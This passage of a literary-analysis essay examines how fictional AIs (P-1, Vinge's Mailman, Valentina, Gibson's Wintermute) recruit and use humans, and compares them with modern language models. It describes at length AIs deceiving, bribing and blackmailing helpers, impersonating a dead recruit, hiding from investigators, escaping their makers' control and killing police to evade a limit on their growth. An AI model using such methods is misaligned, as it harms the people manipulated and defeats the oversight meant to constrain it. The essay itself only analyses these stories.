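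| English | Apparently none | About that of a native speaker |
| Time to override its original program | 20 hours | 48 hours |

P-1 has far worse teachers than Spartacus but ends up knowing far more. Byrd thought Spartacus learned about as much as one could expect in its circumstances, so he judged P-1's achievements "wildly improbable".

He then considered whether P-1's size could make up the difference. He calculated that P-1 had about 250 times the memory and speed of the CYBER 205, which he took to be the largest and fastest computer in existence. He based this on P-1's 5,805 megabytes and a guess at the speed of an average System/360. He allowed that the true ratio might be 25 or 2,500 but argued that it made no difference, because brute force was a poor way to achieve intelligence.

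His example was chess. A computer could in theory play perfectly by examining every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. By a conservative estimate there are 10^120 possibilities, and a CYBER 205 would need at least 10^105 years to go through them. A computer 250 times as powerful would still need about 4 × 10^102 years.

Byrd's last objection was that P-1 would get nothing from its reading. In the novel, it reads three American newspapers every day, along with the complete works of Shakespeare and other authors, because publishers now set their type by computer. Byrd argued that P-1 could look up every word in a dictionary, but early translation programs had done that and come no closer to understanding. In 1981 nobody could write a program that understood English as well as an eight-year-old, or one that could learn to. Byrd thought P-1 could not reach that level even with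 a teacher, though if it somehow did, it might work its way up through children's books.

Byrd suggested an easy fix, which was to set the book in the 1990s, make the computers IBM 390s and make Gregory a genius. IBM did launch a System/390 in 1990, but using a later computer would hardly have answered Byrd's own objection that more power doesn't produce intelligence.

The comparison with Hogan is also weaker than it looks, because it measures one invented machine against another and works only if Hogan was right about how a computer would learn. Hogan had taken advice from Marvin Minsky, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. FISE resembles SHRDLU, a real program by Terry Winograd that could discuss a tabletop of coloured blocks in plain English. Many experts then expected machines to learn about a small, limited setting thoroughly before extending their knowledge. Byrd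 cautioned that he could judge realism only by what people knew at the time.

### Learning English from text

Language models have since learned English by reading. A training program has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text, then slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct one more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Nobody taught it grammar, but it could write fluent paragraphs, translate and answer questions. Later models do all this much better.

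Some philosophers deny that these programs understand what they write. Byrd's argument doesn't depend on whether they do, since he defined intelligence as behaviour "that we would call intelligent in a human". By that standard he was wrong about what a machine can learn from text. Companies do train chatbots further, using people's sample answers and ratings of the program's replies. That makes the programs more useful and polite, but they have learned most of their English before this training starts.

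*Genesis Node* is a small example. A programmer showed OpenAI's ChatGPT a simulator he had built for one of his old computer designs, and their conversation turned to Ryan's novel. He remarked that the design might make a good origin for P-1. ChatGPT offered to write that story and did, and the programmer thought the result "quite brilliant". This is one user's anecdote, but it makes P-1's conversation with Gregory seem much less fanciful.

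The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer (2009) shared Byrd's doubts. In *The Adolescence of P-1*, a blog post named after the book, he recalled loving it at 20 but complained that Ryan skipped the hard part by describing P-1 as an avid reader without explaining how it understood a single word. Sawyer wrote his novel *Wake* partly in response. Its networked mind has to build a basis for understanding first, in a deliberate parallel to Helen Keller's education, and draws on dictionaries and collections of facts that people have prepared for computers. Both critics underestimated how much a program could learn from ordinary text, since language models needed no such preparation.

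Part of Byrd's criticism still holds, beginning with the lack of a method. Ryan credits P-1's "creativity" to its routine generator, as if creativity were a component. Byrd replied that creativity and judgment arise from how a whole system is organised. He borrowed an illustration from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose colleagues' computer slowed down sharply once about 35 people were using it. No programmer could fix this by finding the number 35 and changing it to 60, because it wasn't stored anywhere. Language models support Byrd on this point, since they have no creativity module.

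P-1 also lacks a reason to learn English. Its training rewards it for gaining storage and staying hidden, and a novel by Dickens helps with neither. The matchbox method is a better start than Byrd allowed, since a language model also improves through small adjustments after each attempt. But people chose word prediction as the model's task, so each page of text supplied several hundred corrections, one for each word or piece of a word. Ryan gives P-1 text but no such task. A program that can rewrite itself might invent one, but Ryan doesn't describe P-1 doing so.

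The amount of text is also a problem. If each of P-1's three newspapers printed 100,000 words a day, two years of them would contain about 220 million words. GPT-3 was trained on roughly a thousand times as much. P-1 has books too, but those by the writers Ryan lists would add only a few per cent. Children learn from fewer words, though they have other people to talk to.

The storage Ryan gives P-1, which SF Potpourri found ridiculous in 2014, would be enough to hold a small modern language model. GPT-3 would not fit, because its 175 billion adjustable numbers take up about 350,000 megabytes at two bytes each, or 60 times what P-1 controls. But companies have since released models with about three billion numbers that can hold a decent conversation and fit into about 2,000 megabytes.

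P-1 could never have trained a small conversational model. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and small conversational models need a comparable amount because their makers train them on much more text. A large CYBER 205 could perform at most about 400 million operations a second. At 250 times that speed, P-1 would have needed about 100,000 years, or about 10,000 at Byrd's upper figure of 2,500 times, but it has only two. Byrd thought P-1 had plenty of computing power and lacked a method, but the only method now known to work needs far more power than P-1 has.

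The telephone lines would slow P-1 down even after training. A small language model processes each word through about 30 layers of calculation, with several thousand numbers passing from one layer to the next. If each layer ran at a different site, and the sites were connected at 9,600 bits a second, which was fast for the 1970s, each transfer would take about five seconds. P-1 would need more than two minutes to produce a word. That would be an excellent reason to want all its memory in one room, and Ryan was right to make this the reason it needs Gregory and Hundley.

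### Bills and unlocked doors

Byrd did not object to how P-1 gets people to work for it. He described the approach to Hundley through Gregory and said that Ryan worked out the rest of the story "in a fairly imaginative way". His criticism is about P-1's mind, and a reader could accept all of it and still find the grant, the company and the false flight display believable.

A reader with mainframe experience had the opposite reaction. In *Fiction->History*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Larry Sheldon (2015) remembered thinking in 1977 that the one operating system he knew well would have kept such a program out. He had found the networking reasonable. He had the most trouble believing in the staff P-1 relies on for its money, armies of administrators who never cross-checked anything, paid bills without looking at them and left doors unlocked.

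In a second message, Sheldon (2015) said P-1 was the only book of its kind he could remember in which the network itself was a major character. Another list member fairly corrected him by citing Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein".

Other readers have valued the novel mainly for its program that spreads. Rob Rosenberger, a computer consultant, wrote for *Scientific American* that it and *The Shockwave Rider* helped popularise the idea of software that copies itself. The PorPor Books Blog called Ryan's novel the "spiritual predecessor" of Suarez's *Daemon*. A Canadian television film, *Hide and Seek*, adapted the book in 1984, the year *Neuromancer* appeared.

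## True Names (1981) and Valentina (1984)

Ryan's P-1 chats with Gregory at typing speed, although a mind spread over 1970s telephone lines would probably have thought far too slowly for that. Vernor Vinge based the plot of *True Names* (1981) on that slowness. His networked AI, the Mailman, takes an hour or more to answer a message, which helps it pass for a human criminal. In Joseph Delaney and Marc Stiegler's novel *Valentina* (1984), the program of that name turns to company law for protection.

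Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He finished *True Names* in January 1980 and published *Rainbows End* in 2006. His work influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of AI.

In *True Names*, hackers of the early twenty-first century enter the network through electrodes on the scalp. They see it as a country of swamps and castles and call themselves warlocks. One group, the Coven, plays expensive pranks on governments and banks. Its members hide their legal identities, or true names, even from one another, because anyone who learns a true name can blackmail its owner. This makes the Coven a good place for a machine to meet people, since nobody expects a newcomer to say who he is. According to *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), many early internet users credit the story with shaping their ideas about internet policy.

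The American government recruits the hero by threatening him. Agents discover that Roger Pollack, a novelist in northern California, is the warlock Mr. Slippery, and they order him to find the Mailman. If he refuses, they can take away his licence to use a computer terminal, which 98 per cent of jobs require. As a cover story, their leader, Virginia, suggests he tell his friends that he suspects the Mailman is a government plot, which turns out to be closer to the truth than she knows.

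### What the Mailman offers

The Mailman reaches the Coven as a teleprinter, an old-fashioned printing terminal. A simulated removal truck delivers it to the castle, and the driver and loader, both simple programs, won't leave until the members sign for it. Anyone who wants to talk to the Mailman types a message on the machine. The answer arrives between an hour and a week later and can run to several thousand words. Most members find this dull at first and leave the printouts unread on the floor.

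This is a cautious way to find a first helper. The Mailman puts a channel in a room full of skilled, curious lawbreakers and waits for one of them to take an interest. It doesn't have to pick a stranger and risk alarming him, as P-1 would have had to do if Gregory's name hadn't been in its code.

DON.MAC, a hacker of modest talent who poses as a robot, is the first to do so. He and the Mailman apparently spend months preparing to take over Venezuela, whose government has huge but slightly obsolete computers. After a coup there, Coven members say that DON secretly rules the country and is very rich.

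A country is a well-chosen bribe because these hackers can already steal almost any sum but can't spend it without attracting attention. Another member, the Slimey Limey, has just set up a theft of three billion dollars from organised criminals. To stay hidden, he spreads the money over three million bank accounts, including one of his own, so his share is about $1,000. A hacker who ruled a country could keep the money and would no longer need to fear the police.

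The second recruit is Wiley J. Bastard, who is really a life-insurance salesman from Peoria. He expects a country too, though the Mailman hasn't told him which one. DON's success has persuaded him that the offer is real. But Erythrina, one of the Coven's strongest members, has watched DON for 2,000 hours since the coup without once detecting a person behind the image. She concludes that the Mailman has killed him and that a program now plays his part.

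Wiley joined only a week ago. If Erythrina is right, a program impersonating DON, the previous recruit, helped persuade him. The program would be a useful go-between for the Mailman, a slow machine, because it can chat in real time while the Mailman composes its letters.

Erythrina believes the Mailman's offers are mainly bait. The Mailman draws hackers in until it learns their true names, then destroys them, beginning with the weakest. P-1 recruits Gregory for something he can do for it, but the Coven's members also matter to the Mailman because they are the people most likely to catch it. It keeps its hold on them by deceiving them and promising them pay, and their own crimes make it hard for them to go to the police.

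### How a slow mind passes for a careful person

Near the end, Erythrina explains that the Mailman is a program that needs hours of processing to produce a few seconds of self-awareness. It has run for several years but has had only 15 or 20 hours of humanlike consciousness. If "several" means three, it has averaged two or three seconds of consciousness per hour.

In a live conversation, the Mailman's slowness would be obvious, because he would hear a question and then say nothing for most of a day. A letter hides the delay because it arrives complete, and the reader can't tell how long each sentence took to write. Somebody who answers after a day may have spent ten minutes on the reply and the rest of the time asleep, at work or, especially if he is a wanted criminal, checking that nobody was tracing him.

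Slow mail also limits how much anyone can question the Mailman. Erythrina and Mr. Slippery think that any simulated personality eventually reveals itself by repeating itself or failing to adapt, but at one reply a day, a hundred questions would take more than three months. The Mailman could probably pass such a test anyway, because its letters come from a real mind. That conscious part is too slow for live conversation, which the Mailman's faster programs can hold without understanding it.

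The trick works only if other people accept slow mail, and Vinge gives them reasons to. The Mailman's name and antique printer make the delay look like part of a costume. Some hackers already enjoy pretending to be machines, so the Mailman's mechanical behaviour seems like more acting. Many in the Coven took the Mailman for a clown with cheap equipment until its feats became impressive. The same excuse would not have worked for somebody who had to attend meetings or answer a telephone.

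At the average rate, a week would give the Mailman six to eight minutes of thought, which is a little short for composing 3,000 words. Even with eight minutes, it would have to write almost 400 words a minute, more than twice the speed of ordinary speech. Its unconscious programs may do much of the writing, or it may think faster by this point, since it has been growing all along.

### The wrong explanation

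Mr. Slippery first assumes the delay is a ploy, because the Mailman controls other programs that react quickly. Erythrina replies that the delay is too great a handicap to adopt purely as a disguise, so there must be a real one. She then assumes the messages are travelling a long way.

No place on Earth is far enough away to explain the Mailman's delay. Even a satellite in synchronous orbit adds only about an eighth of a second each way. Erythrina calculates that the Mailman must be at least half an hour from Earth at the speed of light, probably in the asteroid belt. No humans live there, so she suspects aliens. She argues that an old civilisation could conquer a young one by sending only a small crew to infiltrate its computers. The delay should change in a regular cycle as the Earth and the asteroids move, but the Mailman could hide this by waiting longer than necessary.

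Mr. Slippery doubts that aliens are involved but agrees to look. Once the government opens its files to him and Erythrina, they search five years of transmissions from space in three minutes and find no source that fits the theory.

Erythrina was right that the delay was real, but it came from slow thinking rather than distance. A delay caused by distance would not depend on the length of the reply, whereas a slow thinker needs more time for a long or difficult answer. Somebody could have checked by comparing the length of each reply with the wait before it. But random extra delays would have blurred the result, and by then the Mailman's recruits were removing every printout.

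The search becomes a battle. The two heroes seize computers around the world, and DON.MAC, now enormously powerful, attacks them with hijacked military lasers. The fighting takes roughly a thousand seconds, during which the Mailman, at its average rate, would be conscious for about one second. It therefore has to leave its defence to DON, whose lack of imagination lets the humans win. They then find hundreds of trillions of bytes of program deep in the military network. They can't understand the program and overwrite it with random data, without realising that this kills the Mailman.

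Erythrina works this out in the minutes that follow and tells Pollack months later. About ten years earlier, the National Security Agency had tried to write a program to protect government computer systems. It was meant to live inside a large system and gain power and awareness regardless of what the operators did. The managers cancelled the project, but a copy kept running. It carried out its original task by taking control of the system and protecting it from everyone, including its owners.

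Some of this account is Erythrina's guesswork. She supposes that careless researchers left the copy behind, suspects that the Mailman would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail, and infers that DON died. She is also the only person who studied the remains, and she has a personal interest in how Pollack judges them.

Pollack finds Debby Charteris in a cheap flat in Providence. He has brought a gun because he fears that she has taken the Mailman's place. She is an old woman who once designed military software and has had a stroke. She admits she has lied to him. She has adapted the Mailman's basic program to hold her own personality, and she moves more of herself into it each time she enters the network. She expects the copy to outlive her and to be as slow as the Mailman at first.

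Pollack decides to trust her. The story gives him some reason to, since she gave up control of the world's computers when she could have kept it. But he can't test her account of the Mailman or predict what her copy will do. He knows what she is becoming and helps her by keeping quiet, which makes him a very different ally from Wiley.

### Vinge and Minsky on whether it could happen

Vinge got the idea from a real conversation. He told The New York Times that in the late 1970s a stranger contacted him through Talk, an early instant-messaging program, and each tried to find out who the other was. Vinge gave up and said he had to go because he was a personality simulator and would reveal his artificial nature if they kept talking. He recalled realising afterwards that he "had just lived a science fiction story".

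The exchange shows only that a person typing under a false name could joke about being a program. *True Names* makes the harder claim that a program could think well enough to pass for a person. Vinge told Salon (1999) that a friend who read the story soon after publication objected that it went too far.

The 1984 edition has an afterword by Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher who had advised Hogan. Minsky didn't think the size of computers was much of an obstacle to machine intelligence. In the version printed with Vinge's novella, he noted that storage for a million bits had cost a million dollars in 1960 and now cost a hundred dollars. He thought researchers still lacked most of the knowledge needed to make a machine intelligent. Byrd had made a similar point against P-1 three years earlier, but Minsky was more hopeful and advised readers never to say "never".

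Minsky also described how such a program might escape control. In *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), he predicted that people would stop writing detailed instructions and instead tell programs what they wanted. The more freedom a program had to choose its methods, the more likely it was to misread the goal. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such a machine to put its goals before ours.

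This fits the Mailman better than Minsky's own summary, which was that the Mailman has ambitious motives of its own. In Erythrina's account, its programmers gave it its motive. They asked for a system that would protect itself regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes, and did not say what it should do when the operators seemed to be the threat.

Minsky's explanation of the teleprinter is also only partly right. He wrote that the Mailman types because it can't spare the time to disguise itself as a person. But its fast programs can already produce a removal man or a convincing DON.MAC. The Mailman could easily add a face, but people would expect the face to answer them.

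### Valentina's company

"Valentina" first appeared as a novella in the May 1984 issue of *Analog*. Worlds Without End's *Valentina* lists it as a Hugo Award nominee, and Science Fiction Awards Database's *Analog Readers Poll 1985* lists it as the winner among the previous year's longer stories. Delaney and Stiegler made it part of a novel, *Valentina: Soul in Sapphire*, later in 1984. Delaney was a lawyer, and SF Encyclopedia's *Stiegler, Marc* describes Stiegler as a software developer.

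A programmer named Celeste Hackett accidentally creates Valentina, a program that becomes conscious on Valentine's Day. It is the only self-aware being on its network, and Hackett is its only friend. According to the publisher's description on the Goodreads page for *Valentina*, the program escapes from slavery, survives an attack and is nearly deleted. One Goodreads reader credits the novel with the idea that a conscious AI would incorporate itself so that the law would protect its existence. Another found the plot full of corporate law and noted that companies can have the same rights as people.

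The claim to be first is plausible if it means the first company that protects the AI itself, because the companies that Mike and P-1 use in the earlier books only hide the AI's part in a transaction.

Incorporation could help a program because the law treats a company as a person for many purposes, so a company can own property, sign contracts, keep a bank account and sue. If a company owns the program and the computers it runs on, deleting the program damages the company's property. A lawyer can ask a court to prevent this or make the culprit pay, and nobody has to prove that the program is conscious. HARLIE's survival, by contrast, depends partly on an argument about whether it is human.

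A company doesn't create its own starting money, but it can earn some honestly by selling a program's work to customers. It can then use the proceeds to rent computers and hire staff. Unlike P-1's bank balance, the company's is backed by invoices.

The reader who praised the idea added that the novel shows this legal protection to be imperfect. American companies generally need human directors, and somebody has to own the shares. Those people can betray the program, sell the company or close it. Treating the program as property is also risky, because creditors can claim it if the company goes bankrupt. The company can also lose in court, and criminals can ignore court rulings.

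### What secrecy and legality cost

Because the Mailman operates in secret, it has none of these dependencies. It pays no taxes, needs no directors and can promise a salesman a country it doesn't own. But it must keep its records false everywhere, and it fails at a minor office, the Federal Screw Standards Commission, which still keeps its main records on paper. Staff there notice that the computer's version is different. Investigators then check other older departments and find tampering in about 30 per cent of those departments' decision-making programs.

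Each operative an AI recruits gives others another way to find it. In "True Names", Erythrina learned Wiley's true name months before he joined the Mailman, and she uses it to read everything that passes between them. Wiley is too frightened to tell the Mailman. A company's employee has less to hide, since he can have a contract, an ordinary salary and no reason to fear the police.

Discovery is also far more dangerous for a secret machine than for an incorporated one. The Mailman has no legal claim to the computers it occupies, so the two people who find its code can erase it without asking anyone. An incorporated program's enemies have its name and address, but they may need a judge's permission to interfere with it. Slow courts would even suit a machine like the Mailman. It has about a second to think during a thousand-second battle, but would have ten hours or more during a two-year lawsuit,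 and its lawyer could conduct most of the case by letter.

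## Wintermute's crew in Neuromancer (1984)

Wintermute, an AI in Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), exists legally. It runs on a computer in Berne, appears in an official register and has limited Swiss citizenship. The Tessier-Ashpools, a reclusive family who own most of a city in orbit, also own the computer and its original software. Wintermute is not allowed to make itself more intelligent, but it wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer. Because it can't do this alone, it assembles a crew of criminals to break into its owners' home.

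Gibson gives no date for the story, but he had the 2030s in mind. Brigg (2022), in *The Neuromancer Trilogy by William Gibson*, instead places it in the twenty-third century. The novel's hackers call themselves cowboys. They connect their brains to cyberspace, where they see the world's data as shapes of light and the programs that defend it as walls of "ice".

### A legal AI that may not grow

The Turing police enforce the limit on intelligence. They work for the Turing Registry, which lists the world's AIs and is named after the mathematician Alan Turing. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker, tells the novel's protagonist, a hacker named Case, that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". An AI can earn time for its own projects by working hard, but the Turing police will erase it as soon as it starts looking for ways to become smarter.

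The Tessier-Ashpool family planned its two AIs as halves of a single, far greater mind, and Wintermute's programming makes it want to join the other half. Its plot to do so is therefore a crime against the family that also completes the family's own project.

The merger requires Lady 3Jane to say a password at a terminal in the Villa Straylight, her family's home. She is the only one awake, as the family take turns in frozen sleep. The villa fills one tip of Freeside, the orbiting city, and has a single entrance. The fan wiki TV Tropes notes that Molly, the crew's fighter, comes to a mechanical lock inside. Wintermute can defeat electronic locks but can't turn a key. Somebody must also break through the ice around Neuromancer while 3Jane says the password. The Flatline guesses that this means cutting "hard-wired shackles", which a shackled AI presumably can't do for itself.

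Wintermute needs people largely because its makers and the law made it depend on them, whereas P-1 needed them because software can't put up a building. A family member has to speak a password aloud, which leaves the final decision to a human, so Wintermute sends other people to force that decision.

### Corto becomes Armitage

Wintermute's first helper is Colonel Willis Corto, who took part in Screaming Fist, an attack on a Russian computer centre during a three-week war. His commanders sent the men knowing that the Russians had weapons that would disable their aircraft. Corto came home blind, legless and missing most of his jaw. A congressional aide arranged for surgeons to repair him so that he could testify on television, and politicians wrote most of what he said. His testimony saved the careers of three officers who had suppressed reports of the weapons. When the aide later warned him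 to keep quiet, Corto crushed the man's throat.

Corto drifted through corporate espionage, a heroin factory and contract killing, and ended up catatonic in a French mental hospital. Doctors there were testing a treatment for schizophrenia in which patients learned to program small computers, and he was the only patient to recover. Case suspects that Wintermute reached Corto through his computer, and Wintermute later confirms it.

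Wintermute's first contact with Corto is ingenious. Corto had no visitors and no identification, and if he had told a nurse that the computer was talking to him, she would have recorded it as a symptom. Talking to a computer was also his treatment, so the doctors would have had no reason to interrupt it, and they recorded his improvement as a success.

The man who left the hospital calls himself Armitage and acts as Wintermute's go-between. Unlike Mike's Adam Selene, he has a body, so he can carry cash, charter a hovercraft and look like an officer in person. The study guide LitCharts points out that the American government rebuilt Corto before Wintermute did. Both times, he received a new face and a role.

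Armitage is a personality that Wintermute has put in place of the man who would object, much as WOTAN does to its workers by hypnosis. Molly notices that he has no private life and sits staring at a wall until "something clicks" and he goes to work. Of the usual means of control, deception comes closest to describing his case, but a deceived man could in principle learn the truth and object.

### Molly and Case

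Molly has mirrored lenses sealed over her eyes and retractable blades under her fingernails. She has worked for Armitage for a couple of months when the story begins. Her job is to fight, collect the other recruits and finally enter the villa. When Case asks what hold Armitage has over her, she answers, "Professional pride, baby, that's all." She also gets paid, and doesn't seem to need any other incentive. She admits she doesn't know who she is really working for.

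Case takes much more work to recruit. He is 24 and was one of the best cowboys in America until he stole from his employers, who damaged his nerves with a Russian toxin so that he could never enter cyberspace again. He has spent a year in Chiba, Japan, at first looking for a cure and then more or less trying to die. Molly finds him in a rented sleeping capsule and takes him to Armitage, who has bought records on each of Case's aliases and run them through military software. The resulting model predicts that Case will get somebody on the street to kill him within a month.

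Armitage offers to repair Case's nerves. After the operation, he explains that the surgeons attached fifteen small sacs to Case's arteries. The sacs are slowly dissolving and contain the toxin that crippled him the first time. If Case finishes the job, Armitage will supply an enzyme that detaches them harmlessly. Taciuch calls this blackmail in *Neuromancer Part 2*, a set of university teaching notes.

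Case has no way to check whether the sacs exist, and Molly doubts that a scan would show them. She thinks the threat "works either way", and that Case doesn't much care, because she has watched him stroking his new cyberspace computer. She is probably right. The earlier test of a hold was whether the helper would stop if it disappeared. Case would keep working without the sacs, because his reward is doing the one thing he has dreamed about for a year, on the best equipment available. The sacs matter more near the end, when he might otherwise leave with his nerves repaired.

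Armitage pays for the operation on Case's nerves by giving the clinic a program that describes the procedure. Molly calculates that the program would sell for enough to hire twenty world-class cowboys, and she can't see why anyone would spend it on Case. One possible reason is that only Armitage can offer to restore Case's nerves, whereas the other cowboys could have refused, resigned or sold the plan. Case also trained under the next recruit.

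### The Flatline, Riviera and Zion

McCoy Pauley was a famous hacker, nicknamed the Dixie Flatline because he survived brain death when he attacked an AI in Rio de Janeiro that belonged to the Tessier-Ashpools. He later died of heart failure, but the media company Sense/Net owns a recording of his skills and personality. The company keeps it on a shelf, disconnected from any network, so someone has to collect it in person.

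Case breaks the building's electronic security while Molly walks in. As a diversion, Armitage pays a gang called the Panther Moderns to convince the police that a cult has filled the ventilation with a drug that causes murderous madness. The police mistake a crowd of terrified office workers for killers and hold them back, and fourteen people die. A guard breaks Molly's leg.

Nobody has to persuade the Flatline. He can't remember anything from one session to the next unless Case connects him to a computer with spare memory. When Case asks whether he is willing to help, the Flatline asks whether he has a choice. His one request is that Case erase him when the job is over. He is an unusual operative because, like Wintermute, he has no body, but he knows from experience what an AI's ice can do.

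Peter Riviera can project whatever he imagines into other people's eyes. The crew find him in Istanbul, where he has spent three years informing for the secret police. According to his profile, he can enjoy sex only if he is betraying the woman, and he has handed eighteen women over to the torturers. Molly shoots him with a drugged dart, and Armitage then pressures him into joining. Armitage controls his drugs, which Molly buys and hands out. Riviera's job is to perform for 3Jane, get himself invited to the villa and let Molly in.

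The last recruits come from Zion, an orbiting settlement that Rastafarian construction workers founded when they refused to return to Earth. Wintermute contacts the two surviving founders directly, on one of the many radio frequencies they listen to. It plays them music in their own style, tells them to help the travellers, and asks for a particular pilot, Maelcum, and his tug, the *Marcus Garvey*. Case guesses that Wintermute searched their music library and made something it expected them to like.

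Wintermute wins the Zionite founders' help through shared belief, or an imitation of it. The founders think the travellers may have a part in the last days of a corrupt world, and they don't withdraw when Case tells them that the voice belongs to an AI. The novelist Samuel R. Delany criticised Gibson for making the Zionites a stereotype whom Wintermute manipulates easily. Wintermute does get the pilot and the tug it asked for, but the founders worry about false prophets and send a second ship to watch over the tug, a precaution that the Panther Moderns, the criminals Armitage hires, don't take.

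### Borrowed faces

Wintermute first contacts Case directly in the lobby of an Istanbul hotel. Case answers a ringing pay phone, and a synthetic voice gives its name and says it is time to talk. He hangs up, and each phone in the row rings once as he walks back past it.

Wintermute then borrows people from Case's memory. When Case approaches its ice in cyberspace, it traps him in a copy of Chiba and tries to speak through Linda Lee, his murdered former girlfriend. The emotion attached to her makes the scene collapse, so it tries again as Julius Deane, a smuggler who used to sell Case information. Later it appears on a hotel screen as a Chiba pimp, and then as the Finn, a dealer in stolen software who is working for the crew. Wintermute can talk at ordinary speed, unlike the Mailman, which hides its slow thinking behind letters. But it tells Case that switching from Deane to another persona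 would take several hours of Case's subjective time.

These are sensible choices, since Case has done business with all three men and is used to hearing unwelcome things from them. He still doesn't trust the speaker, though, and ends the conversation with Deane by shooting him in the mouth.

By this stage Wintermute has largely stopped hiding from its crew. Molly had secretly paid the Panther Moderns to find out who was behind Armitage, and they gave her the name Wintermute. They also sold her the location of Armitage's private records in London, where Case found Corto's story with no ice protecting it. Wintermute later says it compiled the file itself. Presumably it had expected the two to investigate their employer and left the file for them to find.

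### The family's companies

Gibson says little about where the money comes from. Molly reports that Armitage had no money before and now "gets more all the time." He pays in thick bundles of Japanese currency and compensates the clinic with a surgical program, but Gibson doesn't explain how Wintermute obtained the program. When Case starts to ask, "If you're so goddamn smart...", Wintermute finishes the question with "Why ain't I rich?" and changes the subject.

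Wintermute seems to be buying weapons through its owners' subsidiaries. The best clue is the Chinese military program that Case will use against Neuromancer's ice. It arrives from a firm in Frankfurt. Case has his computer look up the firm's owner, a company in Berne, and after three more steps he reaches Tessier-Ashpool. The subsidiaries look very much like front companies, but they are real businesses that belonged to somebody else before Wintermute used them.

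This would be a safer source of funds than P-1's. A payment from one part of a huge private group to another needs no false bank entry, and the family's shares have not traded in over a century, so no outside investor is likely to ask about it. Most of the owners, who might ask, are cryogenically frozen. The Flatline sees that the arrangement also obscures who is responsible, since he can't tell the parent company's moves from those the AI makes on its own.

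Trading knowledge for services is the riskier method. The clinic's owner applied for seven patents on the treatment and soon controlled three major medical research groups. The Turing police noticed because this was a strange rise for someone running an illegal clinic.

### How the plan goes wrong

Three Turing agents are waiting for Case in his hotel room on Freeside, and they charge him with conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. Every recruit had left a trail for them. They had traced the patents to Chiba and followed Case to America, where Sense/Net checked its shelves and found the Flatline missing. In Istanbul, the secret policeman who had helped to trap Riviera was easy to question because Molly had insulted and threatened him.

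The agents tell Case he can testify at Wintermute's trial or die on the spot. He thinks of the sacs, but the threat of losing cyberspace again later matters less than being shot now, so he gives in and gets dressed. Wintermute has lost him at this point and uses force to get him back. A small pilotless aircraft from Freeside's security system dives at the agents as they lead him across a bridge. According to SuperSummary's chapter guide, Wintermute kills all three agents with robots.

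Wintermute can kill people wherever the family's machines can reach, but it still needs a crew because 3Jane must be alive to say the password. The killings also make the job urgent, since more police will come looking for the three missing officers.

The crew loses Armitage next. Wintermute had warned Case that Corto, the man Armitage was built from, was still "in there, somewhere" and would break through within a day or so. When Corto resurfaces, he thinks he is back in the war, as SuperSummary recounts, and tries to escape in a lifeboat. Wintermute jams the hatch open and he dies. Adam Selene could never fail in this way, because Mike invented him from nothing. Wintermute built its go-between from a real man, so it got his memories along with a body and a military manner. It can manage without Armitage only because it has already begun talking to Case directly.

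Riviera then defects to 3Jane. This was predictable, since the profile that recommended him described a man who betrays people compulsively. Molly had expected it and poisoned his drugs. But her broken leg gives way as she reaches 3Jane's rooms, and she becomes a prisoner.

After his employer dies and Molly is captured, Case enters the villa himself, with Maelcum. On the way, Neuromancer traps him in a simulation of a grey beach with Linda Lee, but he refuses to stay. When he describes the beach to 3Jane, she recognises it as the place in Morocco where her mother developed her ideas, and she begins to take his side. He and Molly then press her until she says the password. Wintermute could hardly have planned this conversation, because the beach that moved 3Jane came from Neuromancer.

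After the two AIs merge, the combined AI keeps the bargains made with the crew. The surviving members are paid, Case is rid of the poison in his body, and the Flatline is apparently erased.

### Profiles and pressure

SuperSummary's character list describes Wintermute as able to predict human behaviour statistically and labels it "Master of Armitage" and "Manipulator of Case". Treating it as an agent is reasonable, since it picks people for a purpose and changes its methods when they disappoint it. Gibson is more hesitant about what sort of agent it is. Wintermute speaks of itself "insofar as I have an 'I'" and compares talking to it with talking to a small part of a man's left brain. The Flatline warns Case that nobody can work out an AI's motives, because it isn't human.

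Taciuch describes the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine, as a "black box" experiment. Only inputs and outputs count, because nobody can see what happens inside another person's head. Wintermute seems to deal with its recruits on the same principle. It collects a record of what each has done, works out what each wants or fears, and uses that to persuade them. It can know that Case will accept without understanding how it feels to be him.

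Wintermute's profiles help it choose people it can influence, but they are much worse at predicting what a person will do on a given evening. Case hangs up the phone, shoots Deane and sends the Flatline crashing through the hotel's computers to find Molly, which Wintermute complains is "outside the profile". It therefore has to keep watching people and adjusting after it has chosen them. It tells Case that it prefers situations to plans and that improvising is its greatest talent. Improvising also suited Gibson, who began the book without a firm outline and didn't know at first how it would end.

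Secrecy matters a great deal when Wintermute recruits its crew but much less afterward, because they keep working even when they know how it manipulates them. Riviera's show for 3Jane depicts him having sex with an imaginary Molly, who then tears him apart, and it revives the worst memories of her life. Molly guesses that Wintermute wants her to hate Riviera so that she will go in after him, and she goes in anyway. Case also carries on, though he knows about the toxin sacs, the psychological profile and the faces Wintermute borrows to speak to him.

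The novel takes a bleak view of people, but it doesn't suggest that a machine could control just anyone. Wintermute chooses a catatonic, a suicidal addict, a recording and a man with a ruinous drug habit. It exploits their weaknesses, which also cause most of the trouble. Molly is the healthiest and least tightly controlled of Armitage's recruits, and she is the most dependable until her leg fails.

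### A captive asset and a stray program

Wintermute has a building, citizenship and the use of a fortune, but a restriction prevents it from taking the one step it wants, so it uses people to remove that restriction. P-1 has nearly the opposite problem. Nothing prevents it from growing, but it begins with no money, no legal existence and only small amounts of stolen capacity on other people's computers, so it uses people to acquire things.

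P-1 can approach its first helper, Gregory, under its own name because he wrote it and is glad to hear from it. If Wintermute did the same, it would be confessing to a crime punishable by death, so it starts with a man nobody would believe. Most of its later recruits deal with Armitage for weeks before they hear Wintermute's name.

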